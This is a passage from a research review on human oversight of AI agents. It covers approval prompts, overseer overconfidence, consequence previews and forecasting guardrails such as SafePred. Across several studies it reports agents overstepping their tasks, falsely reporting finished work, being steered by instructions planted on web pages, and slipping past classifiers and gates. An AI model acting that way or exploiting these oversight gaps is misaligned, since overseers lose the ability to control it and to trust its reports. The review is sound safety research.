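People using the ledger refused 76 per cent of unsafe proposals. The gate and the people faced different cases, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the results give little reason to ask an overseer to confirm a clear violation, since each request is another chance to approve the violation by mistake.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. Another group could set standing rules in advance, but 81 per cent of their rules required the agent to ask first, and they approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions it asked about. Participants may have wanted some of these actions, such as a call to confirm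 a flight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, suggests that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make oversight less safe.

Hossain and colleagues propose letting the gate decide clear cases and sending unknown ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. For example, an overseer might see "The recorder did not cover the program that made this attachment" and could then open the attachment to look for invoice rows. In their test of the monitor, only eight of the 240 cases were unknown.

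A person may also need to decide what a restriction means. For example, if a supplier sent only one invoice, its "summary total" is the same as the amount in the raw row, and a complete history can't show whether the user would mind the auditor seeing that amount.

Automatic reviewers have difficulty judging whether a user has authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge what they agreed to better than a reviewer can infer it from a log.

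### When violations are rare

Half of the proposals in the study were unsafe, but violations are probably much rarer in practice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are violations, and overseers behave as the participants did.

| Result for 1,000 requests | Plain prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations approved, out of 10 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 990 | 83 | 124 | 140 |
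| Correct decisions | 91.2% | 87.3% | 85.7% |

Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger prevents about 3 unsafe approvals and adds about 58 refusals of legitimate requests. The ledger had the highest overall accuracy in the study, but it has the lowest here because legitimate requests outnumber violations 99 to 1.

The ledger is still worthwhile if one unsafe approval does more than 19 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal, because it causes about 19 extra refusals for each unsafe approval it prevents. An overseer would also spend about 17 seconds more on each request, or 4.7 hours over all 1,000. The ledger could be worth using for files containing customers' bank details but not for changes to a lunch calendar.

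The gate's alerts are also less trustworthy when illegitimate requests are rare. In the test of the monitor, 95.5 per cent of alerts were correct. At the same error rates, 1,000 requests, 990 of them legitimate, would produce about 9 correct alerts and 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of alerts would be correct. A gate need not be so disruptive. Anthropic's early classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of actions in real use, which would be about 4 of the 990 legitimate requests, but it missed 17 per cent of the real overreaching actions.

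### Why the rates may not carry over

In the study, 17 of 120 legitimate proposals were refused with the ledger and 10 of 120 with the plain prompt. The 58 extra refusals are scaled up from that difference of only seven. Even if every decision were independent, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 21 fewer refusals to 137 more.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing it fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets they missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

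*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on searches for rare targets. People were just as able to tell targets from other items when targets were rare, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This increase was larger when they learned after each attempt whether they were right. Overseers rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect on approvals may be weaker.

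Studies of people working with agents show a similar pattern. Among Anthropic's paid testers, only 13.6 per cent refused the dangerous command. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in their earliest reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest, while their comments became fewer and shorter. The agents' code may have improved over that time, so this alone doesn't prove that the reviewers had become careless.

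Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate what the ledger might do if overseers became more willing to approve. It separates how well people distinguish unsafe requests from legitimate ones, d′, from how suspicious they must be before refusing:

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of legitimate requests refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In Hossain and colleagues' study, d′ was about 1.26 with the plain prompt and 1.77 with the ledger.

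Suppose overseers refused only 3 per cent of legitimate requests with either screen, as Anthropic's users did with permission prompts, and d′ stayed the same. They would refuse about 30 of the 990 legitimate requests, instead of 83 or 140. But they would approve about 7.3 of the 10 violations with the plain prompt and 5.4 with the ledger. The ledger would still prevent about two unsafe approvals without adding any refusals of legitimate requests.

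## Why people checking agents can feel surer than they should

People who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger were confident at roughly the right times, but every statement on its screen was true, and an agent's own account of its work may not be. In several recent studies, people checked agents' work, missed serious faults and still felt sure of their decisions. Most were reviewing plans or finished work instead of approving single actions, but like approvers, they had to decide whether to accept what the agent gave them.

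### A faster display that missed as many errors

Magentic-UI is an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows the user its plan, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of it, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

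The second study compared three kinds of summary of a finished task. Participants correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the steps.

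For the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
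| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught errors faster with the new display, but they missed just as many and were more confident about the ones they missed. The two extra correct judgements came from people who no longer rejected right answers.

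These are rough estimates because the study was small. The 95 per cent interval for the rise in false confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large effect (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations), and the interval for the time saved includes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

Green ticks on the checklist may have added to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A consequence preview based on the agent's account would have the same weakness.

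### Checks that could not expose the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. For each person, two of the agent's solutions were correct, two visibly failed the supplied tests, and two contained a "silent defect" that the tests did not catch. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

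Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required tests, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its code, but often the extra check could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

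Of the 43 failures, 34 happened because the participant never produced evidence of the defect. In five, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, and in four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but they were about equally confident in both. After they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while their confidence hardly changed. They chose better checks in the second round but did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the study's setup, since one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions".

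Success also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so the average is a poor guide to how often people miss defects in general. How the checking failed is more informative. An overseer could open the records for `exports-old`, confirm that it holds 4,000 files and feel thorough without looking up which programs read them.

### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people recruited online completed six simulated everyday tasks with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. It wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither.

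Three of the six plans had flaws. In the clearest case, the user wanted two currency transactions, and the plan put both into one step although the agent could perform only one action per step. The task failed every time for the groups who could not edit the plan, yet 80 to 89 per cent of the people in those groups trusted the plan.

The results for the other flawed plans are harder to interpret. He and colleagues counted trust as well placed only when someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one, and the groups scored between 3 and 27 per cent on the three flawed plans. But the agent, working alone from a flawed plan, still completed a credit card payment correctly 78 per cent of the time. Many people who trusted that plan were therefore right about the result, even though the researchers counted their trust as misplaced.

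Letting people edit the plans did not improve their trust overall. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, but it lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been flawless. Participants who edited plans also found the work more demanding and frustrating. Checking each step helped in one task, where the agent had a sound plan for a trip to Japan but tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking raised the success rate from 6 per cent to 23 per cent, so most people who checked the steps still ended up with the wrong trip.

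### When developers look at an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large company as the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The developers used settings to limit what an agent could do, worked out a plan with it, and reviewed the code it produced, but they rarely watched it work. They usually gave agents small tasks, which may have made watching seem unnecessary.

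A consequence preview would appear midway through the agent's work, when these developers were least attentive. Someone who has spent half an hour agreeing on a plan may also feel that they have already approved each step.

The developers took shortcuts when reviewing finished code, skimming the agent's summaries and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That assumption failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The developers also tended to trust the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and remarked, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

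Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Two agents that rely on the same outdated document may well give the same wrong answer.

### How often users approve

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built automatic review for the tool. The company's August 2026 figure was 97 per cent.

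Many actions run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules let any program written in a language such as Python run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

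Zhong and colleagues found signs of both problems in 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and a few reports involved both. A preview might have helped with the 31, but in most of the 80 nobody would have been there to read it. People chose which incidents to report, so these counts don't measure how common each problem is.

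You also can't tell from an approval rate why people approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired of being asked. A tool that learns from those approvals could set a permanent rule based on the user's fatigue.

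### Habituation, missing expertise and misplaced trust

An overseer might wrongly approve the deletion of the folder `exports-old` out of habituation, because they have seen so many requests that they no longer read them. They might read the request but lack the expertise to work out what depends on the folder. Or they might misplace their trust, accepting the agent's claim that nobody used the folder when they could have checked the access log.

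Habituation explains less of the high approval rates than it seems to. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before habituation could have set in. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or cared less about a test environment than they would about their own code. A preview doesn't help someone who doesn't read it, and people would probably learn to ignore previews too if every harmless command came with one. They would be more likely to read previews that appeared only for commands with unusual effects.

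A preview could help most with missing expertise. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who can't interpret a cloud storage command can still understand a preview such as "two services read this folder", but will find it hard to tell when the preview is wrong.

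That limitation may matter most for the worst failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents go wrong, such as exceeding their authority or falsely reporting that they had finished. Participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a particular failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had only imagined it did. These ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but they suggest that overseers most need help with the failures that are hardest to notice.

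Misplaced trust is the cause of overconfidence that a preview could make worse, because it gives the overseer one more plausible statement to believe. In the experiments on automation bias, wrong advice did more harm than missing advice. A preview helps only if the overseer compares it with something independent of the agent.

### Asking the overseer to predict first

One proposed remedy is to hide the forecast until the overseer has predicted what the action will do. It builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reported that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI advice. These design features make people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help.

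Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This is a good reason to expect that making a prediction before seeing the display would affect overseers' judgments. A prediction also gives overseers an expectation to compare with the display, which operators of remote arms already had. An overseer who expects the website to lose its pictures and then reads "no effect" has a reason to investigate.

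But none of the recent studies of agents tested this remedy, and some of their results count against it. The participants in Dissanayake et al.'s study were already making an effort, and most of those who failed had not asked the right question. Overseers are more likely to check the log if they ask "Which programs read this folder?" than if they ask "Will this cause problems?", which they can answer with a guess. He et al. found that involving people more in the planning made the work harder without making their trust more accurate. An overseer facing dozens of requests a day would soon type "no problems" out of habit.

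Agreement between the overseer and the forecast can also mislead. Suppose the forecast misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and the overseer's own predictions miss 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 2 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.2). If both judge a folder by its name, they could miss the same action up to 10 per cent of the time, and the overseer would feel surer because the forecast matched their own prediction.

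Asking the overseer for a prediction therefore seems most useful when the action is rare and serious, the overseer knows the system, and the question is specific. Someone who has never worked with the system would have little basis for a prediction.

### Making claims cheap to check

Another remedy is to put the evidence next to each claim so that people can check it in seconds. The side view of aircraft heights helped people judge a recommendation this way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on agents' work with their linked checklist. It probably made checking faster, but people missed just as many errors.

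The study participants' comments suggest that they felt too sure because they tended to check whatever had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The links also led only to what the agent had looked at. One participant could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search was complete.

This is a serious problem for previews because the most dangerous mistake in a forecast is often an omission. If the statement "two services read this folder" linked only to those two log entries, an overseer could confirm that both services read it but not that no others did. The link should open the whole log, with a note that it covers only 30 days.

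Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar for code. A tool could explain what the passing tests establish and list the requirements they do not cover. In the billing task, "Refunds: not tested" would have directed people to the defect. They did not test this idea, and it would work only if the tool recognised refunds as a separate requirement. But it addresses the most common failure in their study, which was that people never ran the relevant check.

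### Asking less often

If overseers stop reading because there are too many prompts, fewer prompts should make them more careful. Yan tested this in the experiment with a simulated day of agent actions. The 113 participants supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action, and another set standing rules. For the third group, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and passed on the rest.

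| Result | Every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Seeing fewer prompts did not make people more suspicious. With model review, seven of every ten prompts concerned an overreaching action, compared with seven of 18 when people decided on every action. Participants still approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw with model review, compared with 40 per cent without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

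People with standing rules blocked the smallest share of actions, an adjusted 20.1 percentage points less than the group who decided on everything (interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their approval rate was high partly because some participants had chosen "never" for a category, which left the remaining prompts to more permissive people. But the totals in the table include the actions that the "never" rules stopped, so this can't explain why the group blocked fewer overall. Yan assigned extra people to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. Participants in all three groups rated their control as high, including those who had let the most actions through.

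Anthropic's results look more favourable to asking people for approval less often. Its classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the paid testers, most of whom had approved them. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so counting those would have raised the number stopped to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it did not assign users to the two modes at random, so differences in their work may account for some of the gap.

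In these results, asking people less often worked because a capable classifier checked the actions instead. The results don't show that people pay closer attention to the few remaining prompts, and one finding from Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that people may not. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, though, an overseer who sees one prompt after hundreds of successful actions will be poorly prepared to refuse it.

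The remaining prompts would therefore need to give the overseer a specific reason for the interruption, such as "Two services read this folder" for `exports-old`, rather than just ask "Allow this command?"

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. This definition is broader than the usual one in research because it includes relying too much on a system even when no other evidence contradicts it.

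The article does not set a maximum rate of wrong approvals or require a test of how many errors overseers catch. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed the defects even though they knew the supplied tests were incomplete. A provider that wanted to know whether its oversight worked would have to plant known errors and count how many the overseers rejected.

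These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant is usually in neither group, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be in the first.

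## Language models as forecasters of an agent's actions

The ledger that Hossain and colleagues designed mainly describes what an agent has already done. Forecasting what will happen afterwards requires a model of how programs and people respond, and researchers now use language models for this.

### What a text world model predicts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of this research, define a text world model as a function:

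ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is what the agent can see at step t, aₜ is an action it might take, and ŝₜ₊₁ is a description of the predicted result, such as a web page, the output of a command or a customer's reply. Developers also use such models to train agents on simulated outcomes, but an overseer needs the forecast for one action.

Accuracy depends heavily on what the model predicts. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which trained models correctly predicted the next state about 99 per cent of the time in structured environments such as ALFWorld, a household text game. The game has fixed rules and one correct next state, but a customer could reply to the same email in many reasonable ways.

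Web pages are also difficult to predict because they can be very long and a typical action changes only a small part of them, so some models predict just the change. Short descriptions of changes worked about as well as full pages for choosing between actions a few steps ahead, but their usefulness declined fastest as forecasts covered more steps. A later step may depend on a detail that the description left out.

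### Showing an overseer several futures

In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) propose "simulation-in-the-loop", in which an agent would show its overseer several possible futures before anyone commits to an action. They argue that overseers control individual steps but have to imagine where each one leads. An agent may compare many courses of action, but the overseer sees only the one it chose. Gaole He also led *Plan-Then-Execute*, the experiment in which letting people edit an agent's plans did not improve their trust overall.

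He and Lim give the example of a trip through several cities. The agent proposes a flight connection with a one-hour layover. It costs less than the alternatives, so a user might approve it without much thought. The simulation shows that this route has a 30 per cent risk of delay. A later flight costs $50 more and avoids that risk, and another option uses an airport the user had not considered.

If a delay means missing the second flight and the risk of delay is 30 per cent, paying the extra $50 makes sense when a missed connection would cost more than about $167 (50 / 0.3). If the risk is actually 10 per cent, the break-even cost is $500. A language model could produce an unfounded estimate of the risk that looks as precise as a reliable one based on the airline's punctuality records.

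He and Lim describe three choices that a designer has to make:

- **Depth** is how far ahead the simulation goes, which involves the same trade-off as Goillau's prediction horizons.
- **Breadth** is how many alternatives it shows. One future can give the overseer tunnel vision, but a dozen may be too many to compare.
- **Granularity** is the level of detail. Running real code gives detailed results but takes time, while a language model's sketch is quick but may omit or invent something important.

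The forecast for `exports-old` would have to extend at least to tonight's invoices, and three months ahead to include the quarterly program. The alternatives might be to delete the folder, rename it or move it to cheaper storage. The forecast would also have to name the affected programs, because the overseer cannot check a claim as vague as "some services may fail".

Three options at each of five steps produce 243 possible futures (3⁵), so something has to choose which few to display. If the agent chooses, it may leave out the future that would reveal its mistake. He and Lim recognise the problems of selecting futures worth showing, unreliable simulations, and the effort of comparing futures. Their paper is a proposal and contains no user study.

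### The missing test with people

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested model-generated forecasts on people approving an AI agent's actions. The closest studies gave people generated previews or simulations for other purposes.

In *Foresee* (2026), people following a procedure could see generated previews of later steps and of what would happen if they made a mistake. One participant used the mistake preview to check an operation when the demonstration video moved too fast. But people could understand that a warning was hypothetical and still see little reason to look at it. The study found that a possible consequence needs to be linked to something the person can check or change now. On an approval screen, the warning "tonight's invoices will fail" would probably work better next to a button that renames the folder instead of deleting it.

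*WhatIf* (2026) had five participants plan emergency responses using crowd simulations in which language models played the people. One scenario involved a tornado and another an active shooter among 12,278 simulated people. Nobody planned without the simulation, so the study can't show whether it improved their plans. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent and sometimes regretted what they had delegated to it. It includes a design for a screen that highlights the step where the agent would exceed its authority, but leaves testing it to future research.

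Experiments on forecasts of agents' actions have used AI models as readers. These experiments can show how accurate the forecasts are and whether an agent acts more safely after receiving one, but not whether a person would read the forecast or notice an error in it.

### How SafePred revises an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Its motivating example is an agent that changes the computer's own version of Python to get a project running. The project then works, but other software that depends on the old version breaks, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system. A check limited to the current screen would probably allow the change.

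SafePred works as follows:

1. A language model turns written safety policies into a structured list of rules and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general rule that actions must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action. Another language model, acting as the world model, receives the proposal along with the current screen in text form, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
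3. The world model predicts the immediate change, such as a dialog box opening. It also describes the longer-term effect, such as whether the action would block a later step or do something irreversible.
4. The world model lists the rules that these results would break and explains why. SafePred converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. This can repeat up to a set number of times.

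The long-term forecast is a single judgement about where the action leads. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate every later step because predictions built on earlier predictions drift away from the real state.

In one case, an agent running a script with administrator rights was going to enter the placeholder "password" at the password prompt. The world model predicted that the password could later appear in logs or shared code. After receiving this forecast, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to enter the password.

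### What SafePred's results show about delayed harm

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent running on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. In WASP's tasks, an attacker plants instructions on web pages. OS-Harm includes similar attacks, as well as tasks in which the agent may cause harm through its own mistakes. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against rules without forecasting.

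| Protection | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but most of the improvement was against immediate dangers. Chen and colleagues classified all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, and only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The unprotected agent already followed the rules in 41 of those 44 tasks. SafePred raised this to 44, so the evidence that it prevents delayed harm comes from three tasks. With a general safety instruction in its prompt, the agent also followed the rules in all 44, but it completed only one of the tasks.

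The paper lists SafePred's completion rate on the 44 long-term tasks as 35 per cent, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 rounds to that figure, which is also the rate for all 100 tasks. The other figures imply that SafePred completed 24 of the 56 short-term tasks, which leaves 11 long-term tasks, or 25 per cent. The agent completed 10 long-term tasks without protection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

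Forecasting also takes more computation and time. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and tripled the average running time. HarmonyGuard took about as long as SafePred.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller neural network that takes an average of 25 milliseconds per check. The network keeps a compressed record of the agent's earlier steps and estimates both the immediate danger and the accumulated risk. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

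To teach the network to recognise such a build-up, Lin and colleagues gave the steps before a harmful action a risk label that shrinks with distance:

risk label = exp(−(steps until the harm − 1) / ρ)

If ρ is 2, the last three steps before the harm get labels of 0.37, 0.61 and 1, in that order. In tests, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 per cent of the unsafe long sequences. When it supervised working agents, it achieved a safety rate of 72.9 per cent and preserved 90.4 per cent of their usefulness.

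DreamGuard outputs a decision to pass, hold or block an action. Like a command display, it doesn't describe what would happen, so an overseer would need another source to explain why it had stopped the agent.

### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from forecasts like SafePred's in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. The agent could choose whether to request an advisory forecast and whether to follow it. When forecasts were binding, a gate checked each eligible action and blocked any whose predicted risk was too high, so the agent had to propose another.

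Four models did simulated office tasks, such as publishing a report without personal details. Each model also made its own forecasts. Each cell below gives a safety score followed by a task completion score, both out of 100. The safety score falls as an agent breaks more rules about tools, files and the flow of information.

| Agent | No forecast | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
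| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Advisory forecasts made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Binding forecasts improved the safety of all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less work. When forecasts from two other models replaced Qwen's, advisory forecasts still lowered safety and binding forecasts still raised it.

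The gate was less successful in simulated household tasks. It raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent, but the other three agents' shares fell. Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT's share was 27.5 per cent without the advisory forecast and 22.0 per cent with it available, but GPT never consulted the forecast in these tasks, so its content can't explain the gap.

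Office tasks used an average of 850,448 tokens each with binding forecasts, about 6.3 times the 134,711 used without forecasts. Household tasks used about 3.2 times as many tokens with binding forecasts as without. Most of the extra tokens come from repeated checks, because every revised action needs a new forecast and the world model has to process the history and rules again each time.

### What agents did with the advice

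In the office tasks, agents asked for advice in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They usually changed their next action after receiving it, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was only 0 to 20 per cent.

Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission. In one case, an agent preparing a formal compliance report asked for a forecast because it could not undo the filing. The world model predicted no violations, and the agent filed the report, citing the zero risk score, but the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. This resembles a person trusting a forecast too much, although the agent's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its choice.

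A gate can also let through a danger that the world model has detected. In one case, an agent in a simulated home had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation had no way to do that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output identified the strip as still live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The task failed its safety check.

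An agent can also ignore a danger that is already on the screen. *SEAM* (2026) placed the fact that made an action harmful in a website's records or in a quoted email. A DeepSeek agent received the page with this fact in every run, yet it took the harmful action in 39 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on the setting. Agents refused when the same harm was stated outright. This is some reason to state a consequence in words for AI readers instead of leaving them to find it, provided the statement is correct.

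### Why forecasts weaken over several steps

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. Given the beginning of a recorded task, world models predicted whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. They predicted up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household tasks.

Suppose an agent that must not publish personal details reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version with personal details, and confirms that it has finished. Only the third action breaks the rule. Reading the report is harmless, so a language model can give a useful warning at that step only by predicting that the agent will later publish the details.

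For several models, recall of harmful actions dropped sharply beyond the current action, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. In the office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was below its starting level at every later step, whichever rules and forecasting method it used. But recall was relatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to simulate agents' environments, and some models' results recovered at the longest horizon in the household tasks.

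Part of the decline is hard to avoid because the world model has to predict the agent's later choices as well as their effects. The researchers scored each forecast against what the agent did in the recording. If the agent happened to remove the personal details, a warning that it might publish them counted as a false alarm, even if the danger was real when the model gave the warning.

Small errors also add up when a model predicts one step at a time. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten steps are right only about 60 per cent of the time:

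0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A model that predicts each step with 99 per cent accuracy will get ten steps all right about 90 per cent of the time, and 50 steps about 60 per cent of the time. To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, it would need an accuracy of about 99.5 per cent per step.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult tasks, more than 60 per cent of ten-step forecasts could be free of errors, but the rest would contain several each. The 95 per cent figure may also come from tests that start each prediction from the true state. In a ten-step forecast, a model that wrongly predicts at step 2 that a folder is empty will base its prediction for step 3 on that mistake. Some errors don't matter, though, such as a wrong timestamp in a forecast that correctly shows the invoices failing.

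A model can be asked directly about the tenth step without writing out the nine steps in between, though it still has to account for what might happen in them. SafePred's long-term forecast does this in a general way. In Qwen3.5-27B's six-step forecasts with the full rules, forecasting step by step gave higher overall accuracy, but asking directly gave better recall.

### How high accuracy can hide missed harms

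In this example, an agent again proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, but the forecast now flags 60 per cent of the harmful actions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. SafePred had a similar false alarm rate of 4.5 per cent when Chen and colleagues had it label individual steps.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 49.5 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 940.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 |

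The forecast is right for 946.5 of the 1,000 actions, or about 95 per cent. But it gives no warning for four harmful actions, and 49.5 of its 55.5 warnings, about nine in ten, are false. An overseer who investigated every warning would look into about eight harmless actions for each harmful one, while an overseer who had learned to dismiss warnings would also dismiss the six true ones.

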